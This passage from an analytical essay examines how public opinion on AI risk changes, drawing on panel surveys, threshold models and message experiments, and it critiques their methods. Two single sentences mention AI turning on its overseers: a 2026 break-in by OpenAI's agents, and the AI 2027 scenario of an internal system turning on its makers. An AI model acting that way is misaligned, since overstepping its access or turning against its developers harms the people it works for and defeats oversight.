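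If replacement matters this much, adults must be fairly set in their views. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tested this with the General Social Survey, a long-running American study that interviewed the same people three times, about two years apart. Someone who really changes their mind between the first two interviews should usually give the new answer again in the third. If the new answer reflected a passing mood or a mistake, they are about as likely to return to the old answer as to repeat the new one.

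One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of these changes had been real, about 129 people would still have given the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The difference is evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey repeated the test on 183 attitudes and habits. About 40% showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the others showed little.

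Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reached a similar result with a different statistical method. They divided the same material into 536 sets of data. Settled views better explained the answers in 71% of the sets, lasting change did in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. They concede that settled attitudes may still change when circumstances do. Their interviews covered only about four years of each person's life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer studies that attitudes change after major life transitions.

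Replacement can also shift opinion only as fast as the adult population turns over. Keskintürk et al. report that support for legalising marijuana rose from roughly 35% of American adults in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later. At the rate in the example, only 17.5% of adults turn over in a decade. Even if everyone who left had opposed legalisation and every newcomer favoured it, support would have risen by 17.5 points, but it rose by nearly 25. Kiley and Vaisey attributed the shift primarily to replacement, but many people must have changed their minds. Their later method detected signs of this in at least one group of respondents.

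### Agreement that nobody can see

Steady replacement cannot explain why public opinion sometimes seems to shift suddenly. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model of how people act, such as by joining a riot or a strike, regardless of what they privately believe. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before they join.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 acts alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one other person acting and joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are taking part.

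If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody else would join after only one person had acted. The number of people acting would fall from 100 to one, even though the average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51.

Suppose that acting means telling colleagues that AI development should stop, and that all 100 people in each group privately think so. Everyone in the first group says it, but only one person in the second does, and the other 99 may well conclude that hardly anyone agrees. If a single outsider then speaks up, the second group hears two voices. The two people with threshold 2 join in, the person with threshold 3 follows, and soon everyone is saying it. A newspaper might report a sudden change in opinion, although nobody has changed their mind.

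The Center for AI Safety hoped that its short statement of 2023 would make speaking up easier in this way. But people's thresholds are hard to measure in advance, so the model can be made to fit almost any silence or sudden uproar after the fact. The example also depends on having only one person at each threshold. In a country of 265 million adults, one person's threshold hardly matters, although a general shortage of people willing to speak up early still can. The model probably suits a laboratory or a legislature better than an electorate.

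### The particular difficulty of a predicted technology

These theories apply to taxes and treaties as much as to AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction face extra psychological barriers. Several of the authors work for campaign groups and want advocates to talk about nearer harms instead, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

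One barrier is that people have no experience of superintelligence to draw on, as they do when judging a school or a tax. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on the *self-reference effect*, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. This research is about memory, however, and people can remember a warning without acting on it.

They also argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death by minimising or rejecting the message. Yet they say that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded in mobilising the public. They explain that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This is a good argument that experience matters, but the film's success weakens their argument about death, because a nuclear war would be as deadly as a hostile AI.

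*Psychological distance* is how remote something feels. An event can feel remote because it seems far off in time or place, unlikely, or likely to happen only to other people. Superintelligence can feel remote in all these ways to someone who expects it in thirty years, if at all, from a laboratory in California. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI.

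Search data measure curiosity, and someone who searches for "AI regulation" may oppose it. The suicides had also happened, so the contrast cannot separate the effect of closeness from the effect of the harm being real. Distance in time may matter less than campaigners suppose, since earlier arrival dates made people only slightly more worried in the experiment UC Merced described.

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up. Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. A person who expects it to grow by one hour every four months will predict four hours after one year and ten hours after three years, when the true figures are eight and 512. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1975 that found this bias, including one in which highly educated people who knew about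 it still showed it.

Exponential growth bias is well documented, but whether it explains attitudes to AI is less clear. Most people have never seen a graph of task lengths, so they have no curve to misjudge. Large majorities already say that AI is moving too fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who presumably understand exponential growth, still put AGI around 2050. The bias may help to explain why AI 2027 felt unrealistic to some readers, as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, but others may have doubted that the curve would continue.

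Disagreement among experts should also slow changes in public opinion, if the television study is right about how much experts matter. Page and colleagues added up favourable and unfavourable stories, so one expert for a policy and one against it cancel out in their totals. When most experts take the same side, the effect can be large. Public support for the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union fell by 19 points between June and November 1979, while retired generals and arms specialists were criticising it.

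Experts have not lined up on one side about AI. Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect an ordinary technology that spreads over decades. But the study assumed that opposing experts cancel each other out and did not test this separately. Their disagreement could itself alarm people, just as a passenger might reasonably get off an aeroplane after hearing two engineers argue about whether it is safe.

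Failed predictions give people who remember them another reason to trust new ones a little less, but there is hardly any evidence that the general public remembers them. Most people had never heard of Goertzel, whose ten-year timeline to a Singularity ran out in 2016, and concern about AI jumped in 2023 despite decades of missed dates. Past failures probably matter more to the journalists and officials who followed the subject, and may affect the public through them.

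### Issues on which opinion moved quickly

Some opinions do change fast. In the mid-1990s most Americans opposed same-sex marriage, but most supported it by 2015, when the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting changes of mind on all six of their questions about gay rights, and suggested that the subject's great prominence had made people unusually willing to reconsider. People may also have learned that a friend or relative was gay, which made the issue less remote, and couples in some states were already marrying without the harm that opponents had predicted.

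Kiley and Vaisey did not find lasting change in more than 5% of respondents on any of their 183 items. If 5% of people moved the same way over two years, opinion would shift by 2.5 points a year. That is about seven times the pace of replacement in the earlier example, but a 25-point change would still take ten years.

Nuclear accidents change public opinion more quickly. Opposition to nuclear power rose after Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Germany's government extended the lives of its reactors in 2010 but decided within months of Fukushima to close them all. In several countries support later recovered, as one would expect if many people had reacted to the news without permanently changing their view.

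The comparison with AI is less encouraging for risk advocates than it looks. Each of these accidents involved the kind of machine people were being asked to accept, and residents had to leave or feared they might have to. An accident with today's AI is only indirect evidence about superintelligence, and people can respond by demanding better security for today's products. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026 also did its damage inside computers, where few people could see it.

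### Which explanations fit the record on AI

Generational replacement can account for almost none of the jump in concern between December 2022 and August 2023. Only about 1.2% of adults turn over in eight months, so even if everyone who left was unconcerned and every newcomer was concerned, the figure would have risen by 1.2 points, whereas Pew recorded a rise of 14. Replacement also fails to explain the direction of later change. In 2023 adults under 30 were less concerned than older adults, so replacement should have slowly lowered concern, but young adults became more worried.

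The jump is also hard to explain with the theory of settled views, because the new level lasted. Vaisey and Kiley allow for lasting changes but say they seem to be confined to major public events, and the arrival of ChatGPT may have been one. A simpler possibility is that many people did not yet have a view of AI. The General Social Survey mostly asks about subjects people have known since childhood, such as abortion and religion, whereas few adults in 2022 had grown up with opinions about chatbots.

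Opinion changed little in the years that followed, and two explanations fit this about equally well. People may have stopped learning anything new from news about AI, or they may have kept finding new reasons for both optimism and worry, such as a useful AI assistant at work and a nephew who cannot find a job. Repeated interviews that asked people for their reasons could distinguish the two. The reasons should stay much the same if the news had become repetitive, but if people were finding conflicting reasons, new ones should keep appearing on both sides while overall opinion barely changed.

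The theory that elites lead public opinion explains the later years less well, since prominent calls for a slowdown in 2026 did little to raise concern further. The theory may become more useful if the political parties divide over AI.

Thresholds could explain why many people favour slowing AI down but few join a march. They cannot explain why hardly anyone mentions AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem, because respondents answer privately. Psychological distance is a better explanation for that, along with competition from prices, immigration and people's other worries.

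Voters rejected data centres in nearly all of the November 2026 ballot measures, which also suggests that opinion changes slowly when an issue feels distant. A proposed data centre is in a specific place, and because the ballot was secret, voters did not have to wait for their neighbours to oppose it first. But much of the opposition was to the building's effects on its surroundings rather than to AI.

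## What experiments with messages have found

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message, which polls cannot do. Researchers choose at random who sees a message, then ask everyone the same questions. The people who see no message are the *control group*. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the message.

### How far one message moves people

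Most of the evidence comes from ordinary political issues. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock found that nearly everyone who receives persuasive information moves at least slightly in its direction, whatever they thought before. The book draws on 23 randomised experiments, according to a profile of him by the research network EGAP (*Alexander Coppock*). In a 2019 draft of the book, he put the usual effect of an opinion article, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding at about five percentage points.

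In one experiment, Coppock and two colleagues gave some participants a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul proposed a flat income tax of 14.5%. One sample was about 1,000 Americans recruited online, and the other was journalists, lawyers and others who worked on policy. In both samples, the article moved Democrats and Republicans towards the flat tax by half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. Among people who had not read it, the parties were more than a point apart online and about 2.5 points apart among the professionals. Because both parties moved by similar amounts, the article did little to close either gap. A campaign about AI might likewise make optimists and pessimists more worried without bringing their views any closer together.

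Coppock also distinguishes between how much an argument persuades people and how much they like it. He imagines an uncle arguing for border security at a family dinner, which leaves his progressive relative furious with him but slightly more willing to spend money on the border. A reader calling Yudkowsky's article in *Time* overwrought is therefore weak evidence that it failed to persuade them. None of Coppock's experiments found information moving any group away from the position it supported. But he thinks people may turn against a policy because they dislike its supporters, which is a reason to choose spokesmen carefully.

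The effects fade. After ten days, between a third and a half of the original change remains, and Coppock had little evidence about what happens later. Suppose a message moves its viewers by five points, keeps half of its effect and reaches 10% of the public:

5 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25

National opinion moves by a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect. The 80,000 Hours video has 8.9 million views. Even if each view came from a different American adult, the video would have reached about 3.4% of American adults, and the same calculation gives a shift in national opinion of less than a tenth of a point.

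Even a message that reached everybody would move opinion by only 2.5 points after ten days, whereas Pew recorded a rise of 14 points in eight months. So no single letter or article of typical strength could have caused that rise, though many together might have if their effects added up. The calculation probably overstates what campaigns can achieve, because people in experiments have agreed to read the message, while people at home can skip it.

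### Giving people an earlier date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people respond more strongly when transformative AI seems close. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and to threaten a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses. The control group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and gave their views on policies such as limits on automation, job retraining and a universal basic income.

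The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally increased neither worry about job loss nor support for the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no more support for the policies. The abstract is a better guide than the university's news article, which gave the impression that shorter timelines made people a little more anxious but also reported that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss.

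Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found 2060 more believable than a date two years away. They may be partly right. In an online discussion about publicity for AI risk, one participant described office workers whose bosses had bought a chatbot and raised everyone's targets, and to whom anyone who talks about how fast AI is improving sounds like the boss. But the result for 2060 does not show that distant dates frighten people more than near ones, because one group can differ significantly from the control group and another narrowly miss significance even when the two groups barely differ from each other.

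The experiment was also rather small for detecting the effects it tested. If the groups were equal, each had 610 people, and a difference between two of them would have to reach about 5.6 percentage points to exceed sampling error. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of the size Coppock usually finds. Menon and Zhang can rule out a large effect of an early date on opinion, but not a modest one.

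According to UC Merced, reading an early date in the experiment did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses. If most readers didn't believe the date, the experiment shows the effect of telling people that AI is near, but is much weaker evidence of what they would do if they believed it. Campaigners who use dates can fairly reply that a short passage is a poor substitute for a long scenario that gives its reasons. They would still have to show that the scenario changes people's expectations, and that those changes affect what people want governments to do. The experiment's questions were about unemployment policies, so the results don't show whether a near date would increase support for a pause in AI development.

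### Whether extinction warnings distract people

Critics of the 2023 campaigns said that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. Half the participants in the May experiment were British, and everyone in the other two was American.

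Hoes and Gilardi showed three groups of participants five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

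The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
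| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was between 0.25 and 0.28 points, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range, which is close to the usual effect in Coppock's experiments.

If the warnings distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only fall was in May, when people rated the harms' impact 0.42 points lower. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests of effects that do not exist would produce three or four "significant" results by chance at the usual 5% standard. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed that standard, with a p-value of 0.051. When they asked again in June with a larger sample, the rating rose slightly.

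*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the study, makes the broader claim that different worries about AI usually go together. The February result supports this, since the extinction headlines also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. The June result was in the same direction but too weak to confirm it, so it is safer to conclude only that one worry does not usually drive out the other.

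This answers only part of the critics' objection, which was also about legislators' limited time. Ratings don't reflect that limit, because a respondent can give every harm a high score. Hoes and Gilardi also reported no follow-up interviews, so their experiments cannot show what happens after months of alarming coverage.

People rated AI as less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing immediate harms, and a catastrophe as less likely, but they rated its impact about the same. This suggests that extinction messages have the most difficulty persuading people that AI could cause a catastrophe or is likely to. Explaining how extinction could happen therefore looks more useful than describing it more vividly, since people already give its impact as much weight as that of other harms.

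### Jobs and children in place of extinction

Trippenbach, who works for the campaigning Seismic Foundation, and his co-authors want advocates to put extinction aside and start with harms to jobs, children and relationships. Their argument goes well beyond their data.

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues showed 18 messages to 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people picked which of four messages would be most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, prevents people from giving everything a high score.

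Of the six themes, jobs came first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it did worst in every group. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality.

The method ranks the 18 messages against one another, so one would come first even if all of them were useless. It cannot show that any message changed an opinion or led to a signature, because there was no control group and participants had no petition to sign. It also relies on people predicting their own behaviour, and an argument can move someone who dislikes it, as Coppock's uncle illustrates.

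Each theme's score also depended on only three messages. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down the theme's average. Without it, mental health scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best about as often as worst. A different set of three extinction messages might have done better, or even worse.

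Relationships were not among the six themes. The case for messages about relationships rests on an earlier survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, where 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The survey is good evidence of concern but does not show that such messages would get people to act.

A PauseAI organiser's informal experience of handing out flyers in the street fits the general ranking. The organiser estimated that between a quarter and a half of people were open to hearing about extinction. Most of the others did not argue, but they paid much more attention when the conversation turned to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes.

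But attention does not necessarily lead to political action. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Similarly, in Menon and Zhang's experiment, the passages about job losses, taken together, made people more worried but did not increase support for any of the policies, including limits on automation. This is the most direct evidence available on a message about jobs, and it is discouraging for a strategy that depends on turning such worry into demands for regulation.

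Trippenbach and colleagues also identified two audiences they thought easiest to mobilise, which they called Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians. Both are more politically active than most people. If Coppock is right that different groups respond to information by similar amounts, targeting these audiences will not make a message much more persuasive, but it may reach people who are more willing to act on it.

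The larger dispute is about the strategy's effects if it works. Trippenbach and colleagues expect pressure over everyday harms to produce rules with wider uses, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy gradually became one political cause.

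One objection is that people worried about jobs will ask for policies about jobs. Retraining and a tax on automation may be worthwhile, but neither stops a laboratory from building a superintelligence. Parents may be satisfied with an age limit on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign could stall at parental controls or symbolic bans that calm the public and achieve little else. The environmental comparison also partly weakens their argument, since governments that greatly reduced smog have found it much harder to limit carbon dioxide.

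Even their preferred rules may not address the danger that risk advocates fear most. Testing before release protects a teenager from a harmful chatbot, but it would not cover a system that a company only uses internally, like the one in AI 2027 that turns on its makers while doing research for them. Audits and whistleblower protection could cover such a system if the law applied to internal use. Campaigners would have to insist on that detail, which is unlikely to interest people who came to protest about chatbots and children.

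MIRI opens its message with the risk of extinction to avoid weak measures of this kind, but doing so may encourage an AI race instead. The two sides most need to know which policies each kind of message leads people to demand, and no experiment described here measured that.

A campaigner who worries about both children and extinction can honestly talk about children without breaking Yudkowsky's old rule that an argument must still persuade people who know the whole story. But if a campaigner sees children's safety mainly as a way to get laws against superintelligence, some parents will probably feel used when they find out.

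### Seventy-nine per cent after three minutes

*Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study by Wilson, an advocate of a mass movement for AI safety, found much larger effects. Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts on catastrophic risk. Reading the text and answering the questions took about three minutes. Afterward, 79% said they had become more concerned, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. He concluded that public views of AI risk were "highly tractable", meaning easy to change.

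One text summarised experts' fears, and another explained why a machine might pursue its goals too literally. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell honest candidates from schemers. The last told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI.

Wilson had no control group. He asked people whether the reading had affected their concern, so they had to remember how concerned they were three minutes earlier and judge whether the text had changed that, which few people can do reliably. The question's wording also suggested the expected answer, and the choices leaned the same way, with one option for becoming less concerned and three for becoming more concerned. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, whom he had been talking to about AI risk for months, and they may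 have wanted to be kind to him.

Suppose he had given another 100 people a dull article about the history of computing, and 60% of them had also said they were more concerned about AI afterward. The texts would then account for only 19 of the 79 points. The 60% is made up, and we don't know the real figure because he had no control group.

A better experiment would ask both the readers and a control group how concerned they are now. If 55% of the readers and 50% of the control group said they were very concerned, the effect would be five points, yet nearly all the readers could still say the text had made them "slightly more concerned". Wilson's 79% includes everyone who reported any increase in concern, so it is not comparable with Coppock's five points.

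The statistics Wilson offers as support compare the four texts with one another, so they don't measure how much the reading affected people. He takes an effect size of 0.228 for concern to mean that the reading had a moderate impact, but it describes how much the texts' average scores differed. If all four had changed concern by the same amount, the effect size would have been zero, whether that amount was large or small.

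The study also cannot show which text is best. The story about gradual loss of control had the highest average, 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, and the explanation of literal goals had the lowest, 1.24. With only 25 readers for each text, differences of this size could easily be chance, as Wilson acknowledges. The story is a sensible candidate for a larger trial, as is an approach recommended by the founder of another outreach group, who said the group's research favoured having a leading AI professor speak at length in a news outlet the audience trusts.

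### New facts or a different emphasis

Persuasion adds facts or arguments, while framing changes the weight of those people already have. Suppose someone scores AI's benefits to medicine at +4 and its threat to jobs at −6. If both matter equally to them, their overall view is the average, −1. New evidence that the threat to jobs is worse, say −8, would lower this to −2. A campaigner could instead leave the facts alone and get them to give jobs three-quarters of the weight:

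0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−6) = −3.5

Framing has the larger effect in this example, though other numbers would reverse that. A researcher who polled people only on their overall view could not tell whether framing or a change in beliefs had shifted it. The poll would also have to include questions about what people believe about medicine and jobs, because framing should change the overall view but not those beliefs.

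Wilson cites a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, which found that 22% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in daily life, and 72% worried little or not at all. These results fit three explanations. Wilson thinks people have not understood the implications, so he wants to explain them. A campaigner who believes in framing would say that many people already accept the danger but give it little weight, so more explanation will not help. Or people may see no point in worrying every day about something that may happen in 50 years and that they cannot prevent.

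Framing can change answers. In the Cold War experiment on communist reporters, one extra question almost doubled support for admitting them. That effect is several times larger than Coppock's five points, but it appeared within a single interview, and the experiment provides no evidence that it lasted even a week.

Framing and persuasion are harder to tell apart in the experiments on AI. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines changed what people believed AI could do, which looks like persuasion. But people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, and five headlines about catastrophe supply examples whether or not they contain a good argument. Menon and Zhang's results look more like framing, since people became somewhat more worried but hardly changed the dates they expected. However, the passages included a forecast, which some readers may have taken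 as new evidence that AI would eventually threaten their jobs.

The distinction between telling people something new and reminding them of what they already believe makes sense, but there is little evidence yet that a campaign about AI can rely on one rather than the other. A useful trial would give one group a new fact about AI, remind a second group of something they already believed, and use a third as a control. Researchers would then survey all three groups about their beliefs, their priorities and the policies they want, and survey them again a month later, when most of a message's effect has usually worn off.
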